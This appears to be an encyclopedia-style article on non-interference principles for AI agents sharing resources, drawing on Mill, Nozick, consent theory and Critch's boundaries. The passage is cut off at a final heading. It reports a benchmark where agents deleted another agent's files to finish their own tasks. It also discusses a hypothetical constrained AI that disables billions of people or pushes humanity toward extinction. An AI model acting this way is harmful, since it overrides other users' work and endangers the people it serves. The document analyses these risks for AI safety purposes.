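# Non-interference principles for AI agents that share a world with other agents

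## What it means for an agent not to interfere

A non-interference principle is a rule that an agent, while pursuing its own goals, must not damage what other agents are entitled to or disrupt what they are trying to do. Political philosophers have used versions of the idea for more than two hundred years to define where one person's freedom ends and another's begins. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted it because software agents and robots increasingly work in places that people and other programs and robots already use.

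Two agents sharing a disk can raise most of the difficulties in defining non-interference. Suppose agent A, a program working for one user, keeps 60 GB of files on a shared 100 GB disk. A second user asks agent B to do a job that needs 60 GB, but only 40 GB are free. B has the technical permissions to delete some of A's files, compress them, wait until A finishes and clears its space, ask someone for permission, or tell its user that the job will not fit.

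The case is realistic. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs room to install a package, finds the disk full and empties a Downloads folder where another agent has just saved a large dataset. In 44.5% of the test runs, agents completed their own task and broke the one already running. Under the paper's definition, two tasks conflict when C_A + C_B > C_R, where C_A is the amount of the resource A occupies, C_B is the amount B needs and C_R is the resource's capacity. The example fits because 60 + 60 is more than 100. A's files must also be the actual cause of B's trouble, so Xie and colleagues check that B's job runs on a free disk, fails or falls short while A holds the space, and runs again once A frees the space.

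### Three choices behind every principle

The arithmetic shows that A and B collide. What B owes A depends on three further choices: whom the principle protects, what it protects, and the baseline, which is the state or course of events we compare B's effect on others with. An action interferes with another agent when it leaves that agent worse off than under the baseline.

A non-interference principle can protect programs, the people who are usually behind them, or both. Suppose A's user left the company a year ago and nobody reads A's output. B may delete A's files if only people count, since no one loses by it, but not if running programs count in their own right. Protecting people also requires B to find out who they are. Xie and colleagues point out that permission to inspect or stop a task does not reveal who owns it or whether anyone has authorised the disruption. In their view, an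 ideal agent would try to finish its job without affecting A and, if it couldn't, explain the conflict and let the user decide. That advice is incomplete when two users share a disk, because B's user may have no authority over A's files.

What the principle protects is harder to settle. There are four main candidates:

- A's rights, meaning whatever the rules in force entitle A to
- A's current goals
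- A's future options, meaning what A could still do later, whether or not it plans to
- a boundary around A that outside influence may not cross without permission

Suppose the administrator has allotted 40 GB to A's user and 60 GB to B's, so A is 20 GB over. A is reading 40 GB of its files for a current job. The other 20 GB are results from a finished job, and A might want them next month. The baseline in the table is what would have happened to A if B had done nothing.

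| What B does | Rights (A's allotted space) | Current goals (A's running job) | Future options | Boundary (A's directory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the 20 GB of old results | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fills the free 40 GB with its own data | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden: A has no room to grow | Allowed |
| Compresses the 40 GB that A is reading, which slows A's job | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed: B can reverse it | Forbidden |

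No two columns match. The rights column is lenient only because A's one entitlement here is to an amount of space. If A's user had a right to the files themselves, B would no longer be allowed to delete them. The boundary is the easiest of the four for B to respect, since B only needs to know where A's directory begins. But it is crude, because it rules out a compression that A would never notice and lets B fill the disk completely.

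Lybäck (1999), in *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, follows the roboticist Maja Matarić in dividing interference between agents into competition for resources and competition between goals. In his example of competing goals, two robots try to put the same two items in different places. Each carries back what the other has just moved, so neither finishes. A bigger disk would resolve the conflict between A and B, but more floor space would not help the robots. A principle that protects current goals cannot protect both robots' goals, so it needs a further rule, such as priority for whichever agent started first. Designers can also fix such rules in advance for all agents, as social laws.

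Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict even when the other two choices are fixed. Suppose a clean-up script is due to delete A's old results at midnight, and B deletes them at eleven. Compared with the state of the disk before B acted, A has lost 20 GB. Compared with what would have happened without B, A has lost only an hour's access to the files. Now suppose A's job will need 10 GB of new space at noon, and B fills the disk at eleven. A has lost nothing compared with the earlier state of the disk, because all its files are still there. But A's job fails, and without B it would have finished. Neither baseline is always stricter than the other. Under a baseline of entitlement, A loses nothing in the second case if it was already 20 GB over its allotment, because it had no claim to the extra 10 GB.

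### Agents, policies and rewards

Much of the technical work on these questions uses a small vocabulary from decision theory and machine learning. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a program or a robot. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it might meet, for instance "if there is room, run the job; otherwise wait". Many AI systems learn their policies from reward, a number that the designer attaches to each step, higher for results the designer wants. The value function is the total future reward an agent can expect from each state under a given policy. For a policy π and a state s,

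V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the agent starts in s and follows π, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the disk example, suppose B earns 10 for a finished job and loses 1 for every hour of delay, γ is 1, and A will clear its space in three hours. Starting from the full disk, a policy of deleting at once has a value of 10, waiting has a value of 7, and reporting failure has a value of 0. Training on this reward will push B towards deletion even if B is not hostile to A, because the reward does not account for A's files.

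The same tool can measure the damage from A's side. If A could expect a total reward of 8 before the deletion but only 3 afterwards, because it needs five hours to rebuild its files, the drop of 5 is a measure of the interference. To calculate this drop, B has to know or guess A's goals, which may be the hardest part in practice.

B can treat that damage as a penalty or as a constraint. With a penalty of 5, deleting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 7, so B waits. But if A needs six hours instead of three, waiting is worth only 4 and B deletes. A penalty therefore protects A only while B's stakes stay low, and someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. A constraint, which philosophers call a side constraint, rules out deletion however long the wait and whatever the stakes. B would then let an urgent job fail to protect a file that A's user would gladly have given up if asked. This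 is why consent matters so much to the stricter versions, in which permission from the affected agent makes an otherwise forbidden act acceptable.

A bare non-interference principle also doesn't require agents to help each other. If A's job is about to run out of space and B could free some of its own, B may carry on with its work. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the difference between hindering and not helping matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and their opponents almost universally disagree. Which of the two an agent has done also depends on the baseline. Suppose B clears A's temporary files every night for a year, then stops. B has hindered A if the baseline is the usual course of events, but has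 only stopped helping if the baseline is a world without B.

### Mill, equal liberty and domination

The best-known ancestor of these principles is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) argued that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. This limits what society may do to individuals, but a few pages later Mill gives a corresponding limit on individuals themselves. He describes freedom as pursuing our own good in our own way, provided we do not try to deprive others of theirs "or impede their efforts to obtain it", which covers both what people have and what they are trying to do.

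Mill made all three choices, though he did not set them out as such. His principle protected adults, but not children or people in what he called "backward states of society", for which he thought despotism a legitimate form of government. Nor did it protect every goal. A person who wins a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, and the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) denies the losers any right to be spared this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. In the disk example, A has no complaint if B claims the free 40 GB a moment before A would have, but does if B gets the space by falsely reporting that A has finished. As for the baseline, Mill accepted that a person can harm others by inaction as well as by action, and thought society could rightly compel some positive acts, such as giving evidence in court or saving a life. But he held people answerable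 for doing evil as a rule, and for failing to prevent it only as an exception. He also exempted conduct that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

Mill's principle is firm in daily use, but he based it entirely on utility, in the broad sense of people's permanent interests, and disclaimed any appeal to abstract right. He therefore did not treat it as a constraint that nothing can justify or overturn.

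Eight years earlier, Herbert Spencer had proposed a similar principle, which became known as the law of equal liberty: each may do all that he wills, provided he does not infringe the equal freedom of any other. Spencer's standard is an equal share of freedom, whereas Mill's is harm. On one natural reading, A and B would each get 50 GB. A is then 10 GB over its share and B's job is 10 GB too big, so neither can do what it wants without the other's agreement.

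A principle of this kind concerns what B does, but some philosophers think it should concern what B could do. On the older view, a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with his choices. Republican theorists, of whom Philip Pettit is the most prominent, define freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. On the older view, the slave has a good deal of freedom and gains more as he learns to keep the master in a good mood, which many people find absurd. Critics object that non-domination is just non-interference made secure. Pettit replies that the slave still has a master, however kind, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power, since improving his character would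 leave the relation as it was. Jonah Goldwater defends the older view by arguing that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference once one sees its full scope. If B's permissions let it erase A's files on the disk at will, a republican would call A insecure even if B never touches them, and would change the permissions before trying to improve B's behavior.

### A non-interference clause for machines

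In computer security, "noninterference" has a separate technical meaning, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands do not affect what the second group can see. This property concerns the flow of information between users, so B would break it merely by changing the free-space figure on A's screen.

*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014), an essay on what goals one might safely give to very capable autonomous systems, proposes the ethical idea as part of AI design. Özkural's simplest safeguard gives the system a fixed region of space and time and a fixed amount of energy, and the system stops for new orders when they run out. He adds a non-interference clause because, in his view, a system confined to its own region could still do things there that change the world outside. He regards this clause as a generalisation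 of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and as "more difficult to specify" than the resource limit.

The versions he lists differ a good deal in strength. The AI might have to avoid all physical interaction with any agent, or only physical damage to one, or any action that shortens an agent's life. Another version, the "prime directive", would forbid interfering with the activities of any other intelligent agent. On the shared disk, a ban on all interaction would probably stop B from running at all, since every write uses hardware that A is also using. A ban on physical damage would let B delete everything, because erasing files leaves the machine intact. The prime directive comes closest to what A's user would want, but it protects only intelligent agents, and B would have to decide whether A is one.

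Özkural suggests that a machine might learn to obey the directive by seeking "directional probabilistic independence" between itself and the causal neighbourhood of the other agent. The machine would choose actions that do not change the probabilities of events around that agent, while the agent could still affect the machine. Özkural sketches this in a sentence and gives no formula or experiment. As stated, the condition is very strong because it rules out good influences as well as bad ones.

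Özkural himself wrote that an agent with no other constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company". Conversation changes what other people think and do, so an agent that must have no effect on them cannot converse. He therefore wanted to supplement the clause with social instincts, including a form of attachment learning in which the machine stays near a chosen human and imitates that person, and perhaps a built-in desire to belong to human society. Asking A's user for permission is among the most considerate of the five things B could do about the full disk, but full independence would forbid it along with deletion, because the question changes what A's user does next.

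## Ethical arguments: respect for autonomy, side constraints and consent

A rule that forbids B even to ask for permission is too strict to be useful. Moral philosophers have defended narrower rules, which forbid some ways of affecting other people and allow the rest. The best-known modern version is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues that individuals have rights that no person or group may violate, even for a very good social end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes these rights as claims against interference that people can waive. A boxer who agrees to a match waives, for that match, his right not to be hit on the nose.

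### Side constraints and the case for minimising

An agent that cares about rights could make it a goal that as few violations as possible occur, no matter who commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of someone who punishes a person he knows to be innocent, in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate even more rights. Nozick preferred to treat rights as side constraints, which bind an agent even when breaking one would mean fewer violations overall. Write vᵢ(x) for the number of violations agent i will commit if B does x, and G(x) for how well x serves B's goals:

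- Goal: choose the x that minimises v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x).
- Side constraint: choose the x with the highest G(x) among those for which v_B(x) = 0.

A side constraint against violations and a goal of minimizing them require different actions when one violation would prevent several. Suppose a larger disk holds six users' directories of 60 GB each, all equally valuable and none with a copy elsewhere. Five agents need 12 GB each, and each is about to wipe a different user's directory to get it. B can stop all five only by wiping the sixth directory, A's, which would free the 60 GB they need in total. An agent with the goal of minimizing violations would wipe A's directory, because one violation is fewer than five, but an agent under a side constraint would not.

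Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and rules and not only by outcomes. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2022) raises the question of why, if respecting everyone's rights is equally important, we should not minimise the number of violations. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a person whose one violation would stop two other people from committing similar ones. Intuitively, her violation is still wrong, because she has the same obligation as the other two and their failings do not release her from it. But critics of side constraints want an explanation for this intuition.

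Nozick's own explanation starts from the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health, because the same person bears the pain and enjoys the benefit. Society is not a larger person who benefits in this way when one of its members is sacrificed. If B wipes A's directory, one user loses and five others benefit, and in Nozick's view talk of an overall social good hides this.

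The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two gaps in the argument. First, a defender of minimising doesn't have to believe in a social super-person. She can hold that a smaller total burden is always better, and that the patient's choice is merely a case in which one person bears all of it. Second, even if burdens on different people can't be added together, it follows only that A's user has no duty to make the sacrifice, not that B would wrong A's user by imposing it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) similarly objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Someone could accept that persons are separate and conclude only that their rights carry great weight.

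The most popular reply to the paradox is that constraints are agent-relative. Each agent has a reason not to commit violations itself, but this gives it no reason to keep the overall number down. B is responsible for whether it deletes A's directory, and the other five agents are responsible for their own deletions. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* describes a case this reply does not settle, in which the same agent would commit all the violations. This could easily happen with software. Suppose B has already launched five deletion jobs that it can no longer cancel and that will run at midnight if the disk is still full. If B's duty were to keep its own total low, it should wipe A's directory now to free space. The paper rejects that view and treats constraints as relative to the time of action as well as to the agent.

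*Constraints, you, and your victims* instead bases the constraint on the relation between an agent and its would-be victims, and argues that this explains why we may not commit one violation even to prevent more violations of our own. Others, such as Frances Kamm, begin with the victim's standing. If morality allowed anyone to sacrifice A's user whenever that prevented more sacrifices, every user would have a lower standing, including the five whom B saved.

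These replies explain why B should hold back, but not why anyone else should want it to. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, an essay on a "new paradox" of deontology, distinguishes quiet from robust versions of the theory. On the quiet version, constraints give reasons only to the agent who is choosing, and bystanders may hope that it does whatever has the best results. On the robust version, bystanders should also want the agent to refrain. The essay argues that deontologists have strong reasons to prefer the robust version, and then uses the new paradox to argue against them. The dispute matters to anyone who builds agents, because a designer who accepts constraints in her own life, but only on the quiet version, might still prefer to build a B that minimises.

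### When two agents' plans are consistent

Nozick starts from rights. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) derive a prohibition similar to his from what it means to act for reasons. They state it precisely enough for engineers to apply it to a machine's rules.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) begin with the action plan, a rule of the form "if these reasons hold, do this". The reasons are the considerations that the agent takes to justify the action, not the psychological causes of its behaviour. They must also be stated as generally as the agent actually holds them. Their example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss on time. If he would do the same to collect his children from day care, his true reason is that it is important to be on time, and he cannot make his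 plan look harmless by describing it more narrowly.

An agent should not adopt a plan that it is rationally bound to regard as inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Let agent i have reasons Rᵢ for action Xᵢ, and agent j have reasons Rⱼ for action Xⱼ. (The letters differ from the original so that A and B can remain the names of the two programs.) For agent i, the plans are consistent when

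◇ᵢ P(Xᵢ ∧ Xⱼ) ∨ ¬□ᵢ P(Rᵢ ∧ Rⱼ).

Here P(S) means that S is physically possible, ◇ᵢ S that agent i can rationally believe S, and □ᵢ S that rationality requires i to believe S. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Agent i's plan passes if i can rationally believe either that both actions could happen together or that the two sets of reasons could never hold at once, since then the two plans would never apply at the same time. It fails only if rationality requires i to believe both that the actions exclude each other and that the reasons could hold at once.

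The argument for the principle relies on the universality of reason, the idea that whether reasons justify an act cannot depend on who has them. If B's reasons justify wrecking A's plan, the same reasons would justify A in wrecking B's. B must then endorse having its own plan wrecked in that case. Kim and colleagues regard this as a contradiction, since B is deciding not to do what it decides to do. That last step is open to doubt, because a chess player can agree that her opponent has every reason to take her queen without having decided to lose it. Kim and colleagues mainly aim to show how ethical principles and observed facts fit together, so they do not try to defend deontology in detail.

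*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives the clearest version of Hooker and Kim's street-crossing example. Agent j wants to catch a bus and plans to cross the street if the stop is on the other side and no cars are approaching. Agent i sees a car that j has not noticed and pulls j back. Agent j cannot both cross and be held back, but the two plans are consistent because j's reasons include "no cars are approaching" and i's include "cars are approaching", so their reasons can never both apply. Agent i has therefore respected j's autonomy despite using force. Hooker and Kim also describe the case without a car, where pulling j back violates j's autonomy because nothing in i's reasons contradicts j's.

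The principle therefore protects j's plan with all its conditions, which may differ from what j is doing or wants at that moment. This means agent i has to know j's reasons. If j were a stunt performer who meant to cross regardless of traffic, pulling j back would violate the principle even with the car coming.

On the shared disk, B's plan is "if my job needs 60 GB and only 40 GB are free, delete A's files". A's plan is "if my job is running, read my files". The two actions are incompatible, and the reasons for both apply now, so B may not delete the files. The 20 GB of old results are a less clear case, because A might want them but might not. Hooker and Kim hold that a preference is not an action plan, so if A has no plan that involves the results, deleting them does not violate A's autonomy. But A may have the plan "if my user asks about the finished job, open the results". The user could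 ask at any time, so even this conditional plan requires B to leave the results alone.

The test can forbid acts that are not wrong. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, imagines two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. Whoever gets there first and takes it thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. Two agents that both want the free 40 GB are in the same position. One solution is to include a convention in each guest's reasons, such as "if I get there first, take it". Only one guest can be first, so their reasons cannot both apply and their plans become consistent. But this works only if both already accept first come, first served, and the test cannot supply that convention.

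The autonomy principle can also protect too little, because it covers only ethical plans. Kim and colleagues argue that an unethical plan has no coherent set of reasons and so is not strictly an action plan. Interfering with one therefore does not violate autonomy, which is how they allow self-defence. A plan is unethical if it fails their generalisation principle, which requires an agent to be able to believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch fails this test because shops would lock up their watches if everyone with the thief's reasons stole them. Suppose A is 20 GB over its storage allotment because there is room to spare. If every user acted for that reason, there would be no room to spare, so B could decide that A's plan is unethical and delete the excess without violating autonomy. But B would then be judging A's ethics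 when B itself benefits from finding the plan unethical.

### Why checking agents one at a time is not enough

Suppose B wants 35 of the free 40 GB, and agents C and D each plan to write 4 GB. B's plan fits with either C's or D's alone, since 35 + 4 = 39. But together the three need 43 GB, so one of them must fail, although C and D would have had plenty of room without B. Kim and colleagues use the example of someone who throws a bomb into a crowd. The thrower can rationally believe of each person that he or she will survive, and so passes the test for each one, but cannot rationally believe that they all will.

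Hooker and Kim therefore formulate a principle of joint autonomy. With the same letters as before, agent i violates the joint autonomy of agents 1 to n when

□ᵢ P(Rᵢ ∧ R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ) ∧ □ᵢ (Xᵢ ↪ ¬(X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₙ)).

Agent i must believe that everyone's reasons could hold at once, and that its own action interferes with the others' combined actions. Kim and colleagues add that the others' plans must be consistent with each other. Otherwise C and D could blame B for a conflict they already had with each other. Interference, written ↪, runs one way only, because Hooker and Kim do not want to say that a person crossing the street interferes with the person pulling her back. They do not analyse interference any further and assume it is clear enough in practice, which leaves the choice of baseline open.

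Both versions of the test apply only when the agent is rationally bound to believe that it will interfere. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who sees a pedestrian dash in front of the car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it violates autonomy. Braking passes, because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind will stop in time, even if that is improbable. This seems right, but a driver who braked just as hard for fun would also pass. Only another of their principles, which requires the agent to choose the permissible action with the highest expected total benefit, would count against the second driver. The test would also let B fill the free space on the disk knowing that A's job would probably crash, and would leave B to weigh up that risk.

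### Consent and its abuses

In this scheme, consent works by changing the other agent's plan. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who enters an institution on the understanding that he may lose certain privileges if he refuses medication. A rational plan to use those privileges must then be conditional on his taking the medication, so the staff do not interfere with his plan if they withdraw the privileges after he refuses. Similarly, if A's user has agreed that anyone may delete results more than 30 days old when the disk is full, A's plan to read those results must allow for their deletion.

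In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) asks what makes such an agreement valid. He observes that consent makes the difference between borrowing and stealing. Ideally, he thinks, an agent should have the consent of anyone its action may harm. If Alice's agent posts a picture of her with her friends, it needs the friends' consent as well as Alice's. Singh groups the criteria for valid consent under three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

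| Standard | What valid consent requires | How it could fail on the shared disk |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The person communicates consent and acts without coercion | A's user never replied, and B took silence for a yes |
| Subjective | The person is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent and has true and complete beliefs about the relevant facts | A's user clicked "OK" in the belief that B wanted only temporary files |
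| Practical | The rules in force allow the consent, and the other party neither dominates nor misleads the person | B's user is the manager of A's user and would punish a refusal |

Much of what passes for consent in computing fails several of these. Singh traces the usual practice to a 1960s privacy doctrine called notice and choice, under which a company need only disclose what it does with people's information and ask them to agree. The practice spread because it is easy to implement. But people cannot work out how a company will combine and share their data, and they accept whatever terms it offers because the terms are complex and not negotiable. John Locke's theory of tacit consent has a similar problem. Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it, and Singh cites Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes the idea of consent meaningless, because those who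 consent and those who don't are subject to the same laws. A login message stating that all users of the disk accept the deletion of their files would have the faults of both notice and choice and tacit consent.

Even free and informed consent may not be enough to protect autonomy. McDonald imagines a self-driving car whose buyers agree that it will lock them in unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. The car passes the plan-consistency test because the buyers agreed. But McDonald thinks it violates their autonomy, and appeals to Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat a person, including our own future self, merely as a means. Nozick, by contrast, would have allowed adults to sell themselves into slavery, according to LibreTexts.

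Nozick was less willing to let people harm others without consent and compensate them afterwards. Suppose B gains 10 by deleting A's files and A loses 5. If B pays 5, A is no worse off, but B keeps the whole surplus, whereas A's user could have bargained for a share if B had needed consent. A general permission to harm and pay would also make everyone afraid. If anyone could break your arm as long as they compensated you, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did.

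Software can easily check some of Singh's criteria, such as whether the person replied and had the authority to do so. It is much harder for a program to tell whether the person understood, was paying attention or felt free to refuse. Theorists also disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. It is unclear how an unspoken thought could give anyone else permission or, if consent is communication, whether someone who presses the wrong button has consented. Courts usually examine consent after the event, but B needs to judge it beforehand. Singh leaves open how an agent could obtain explicit consent without being tedious. If B asked about every file, A's user would soon stop reading the questions, and the answers would no longer meet the requirement of attention.

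### Agents that keep the rules and are still dangerous

A very capable agent might not be safe even if engineers could build such constraints into it. The philosopher William D'Alessandro argued this in a draft, *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023), and at greater length in the journal article *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). He notes that deontologists today often avoid absolute rules. Moderate deontologists hold that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, so killing one person to save another is wrong, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable.

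D'Alessandro applies this asymmetry to having children. A new person will suffer some harms and enjoy some benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits are three times as large as the harms, but that a harm counts ten times as much as a benefit of the same size. Creating the person would then be wrong, because the weighted harms outweigh the benefits by ten to three. Some philosophers already oppose procreation on similar grounds, and D'Alessandro worries that a powerful agent might act on this conclusion.

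If constraints are agent-relative, the agent has no duty to stop other people from having children. But it may expect people to use it, or its successors, to settle other planets or create digital minds. It would then foresee committing a vast number of violations itself, much as B did with the five deletion jobs. D'Alessandro writes that if the agent may minimise its own violations, painlessly disabling about 10¹⁰ living people is an easy choice when the alternative is probably to create 10²³ or more. An agent that refused to commit any violation, even to prevent more of its own later, might still try to persuade humanity to die out.

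One reply is that such an agent would switch itself off or refuse to help. D'Alessandro answers that its owners would probably replace it, and that it might feel responsible for what its replacement did. A referee objected that a woman with a clone has no special duty to prevent the clone's misdeeds. D'Alessandro thinks a modified copy is more like the same person after brain surgery, though he admits the question of identity is contentious. Another objection is that constraints would rule out manipulating people. He replies that it is hard to say where very skilful persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

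Any absolute safety rule added on top, such as "never kill people", has to specify how much risk it forbids. Almost every act has some tiny chance of causing a death, so a ban on any risk would stop the agent from acting at all. If the rule bans only risks above some threshold, the threshold would be arbitrary, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

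D'Alessandro accepts Charlotte Unruh's reply to a related argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. They point out that everyday acts, such as driving to the shops, slightly change who is later born and so help to cause all the harms in those people's lives. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. Unruh answers that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when the behaviour increases someone's prior risk of suffering harm, which a trip to the shops need not do. Her baseline is, in effect, each person's level of risk before the act. This removes the argument for doing as little as possible, but it is less clear that it answers the argument about having children.

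D'Alessandro assumes in all his scenarios that an agent would follow its principle to a conclusion that most people who hold the principle would reject. He argues that people would take the conclusion as evidence against the principle, and that we cannot rely on a machine to do the same. He offers no tests of this prediction about behaviour. In replies to readers of the draft, he agreed that powerful AI would be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering".

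He thinks Nozick's kind of theory may avoid some of these problems, because creating a person need not involve using that person impermissibly. But the theory has a different weakness that matters more for non-interference, which is that an agent could legitimately acquire most of a vital resource and refuse to sell it at a price people could afford. On the shared disk, an agent could similarly claim every free gigabyte without touching anyone's files.

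The dangers therefore depend on which version of deontology the engineers choose. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and found that a significant amount of the research refers to deontology without saying which type. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed building ethical principles into AI as one of several approaches to safety, alongside human oversight, research into how models work internally, and corrigibility (a system's acceptance of correction).

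### From reasons to a working agent

Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the agent with obligations. She may give the machine a rule only if it is ethical for her to do so. This partly answers the worry about bystanders. A designer who gives B a rule for deleting other people's files has adopted a plan herself, and her plan has to be consistent with the plans of those people.

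An ethical argument can show her that her reasons for the rule are incoherent, or that A's user would have a fair complaint, but it cannot make B follow the rule she chooses instead. D'Alessandro says that a morally aligned system must have rules with a good claim to be called moral, be able to apply them to almost any action, and behave in ways they largely guide. Philosophers can argue about the content of the rules, but engineers have to achieve the rest, and D'Alessandro assumes for the sake of argument that they can.

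Kim and colleagues deal with this by requiring the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to consist of explicit if–then rules, which a programmer can read and check. McDonald objected in 2022 that their tests require judgments about rational belief and other agents' reasons that no machine could then make. This objection is much weaker now that language models can easily discuss A's plan and B's plan. But these models' behaviour comes from training, and they have no such rule base to inspect. A model might apply the consistency test correctly when asked about it and still delete A's files when its own job runs out of space.

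## Boundaries as the thing an agent must not cross

Kim and colleagues' consistency test requires B to know A's reasons, and measuring the damage to A's expected reward requires B to know A's goals. Some AI safety researchers prefer a rule that B can follow without knowing either: B should leave the inside of A alone and affect A only through the channels A normally uses to perceive the world.

Critch (2022) worked out the most detailed version of this idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a firewall and a national border, and Lakin (2023) collected them in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. Critch does not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary. On this approach, an agent respects a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact and does not have to work out what the bacterium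 prefers.

Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because outsiders can check them. Two observers who disagree about what an agent wants can still agree on how much information flows into it and by what route. He expects very different parties to agree more easily on norms stated in these widely shared terms than on anyone's particular tastes. He also suspects that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. He labels this as speculation and doesn't offer a theorem, though he thinks there is one to be found.

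### Critch's definition

Critch defines a living system by four conditions:

- It is part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which he calls the viscera, from everything else.
- The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries influence inward.
- The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

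Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a series of states in which each depends only on the one before. The state at time t divides into the viscera Vₜ, the active boundary Oₜ, the passive boundary Iₜ and the environment Eₜ. (O and I, for "out" and "in", replace Critch's letters because A and B already name the two programs.) Together, these four variables describe the whole world without overlap, but they need not match separate regions of space.

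In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the variables inside it from those outside. Once we know the blanket's state, we learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because influence enters through one part and leaves through the other, and approximate because real membranes don't separate the inside from the outside perfectly.

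He measures the leaks with mutual information. MI(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. There is one measure for each direction:

Infiltration = Aggₜ MI((Vₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Oₜ, Iₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ MI((Iₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Oₜ, Iₜ, Eₜ)

Agg combines the values from the time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is information from the environment that reaches the viscera or the actions without going through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is information from the viscera that gets out without going through the active boundary, as would happen if someone could read A's mind. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

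The fourth condition uses a decision rule, which takes the current viscera and boundary and gives the probabilities of the system's next internal state and action. Because the rule leaves out the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The system survives for as long as the rule keeps describing it well, whether or not its decisions are clever, so an agent that makes foolish decisions also has a boundary.

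### One program with one inbox

Suppose program A consists of a memory, an inbox and an outbox. The inbox is the only permitted way in. Every hour B tosses a fair coin, and the result appears in A's inbox an hour later. An hour after that, A copies its inbox into its memory, and then its memory into its outbox. B's coin therefore influences everything A does, but infiltration is zero, because anyone who knows A's inbox and memory can predict A's next state without looking at B.

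Now suppose B writes its latest result directly into A's memory. A's earlier state contained no information about that result, so A's next state contains one new bit about B, which makes this a crossing. The table gives the infiltration for this and other cases.

| What B does | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| Sends each result to the inbox | 0 bits |
| Writes each result straight into A's memory | 1 bit |
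| Writes straight into memory once, at a fixed time, in 100 hours | 0.01 bits on average; 1 bit at the maximum |
| Decides at random each hour, with a 1% chance, whether to wipe A's memory | At most 0.08 bits |
| Wipes A's memory every hour without fail | 0 bits |

The last two rows show that infiltration does not measure damage. A yes-or-no event with a 1% chance carries about 0.08 bits, however many gigabytes the wipe destroys, and an event that is certain carries none. Only the fourth condition detects the hourly wipe, because "copy the inbox into memory" no longer describes what A does. The measure also depends on which histories of the world we consider possible and how likely we think each is. If we never considered that B might wipe the memory, we would find no leak.

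Even a real boundary crossing may be harmless. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's own decision rule determine whether Bailey opens up, Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. This is a minimal form of consent that even single-celled organisms can give.

### A guardian that protects only boundaries

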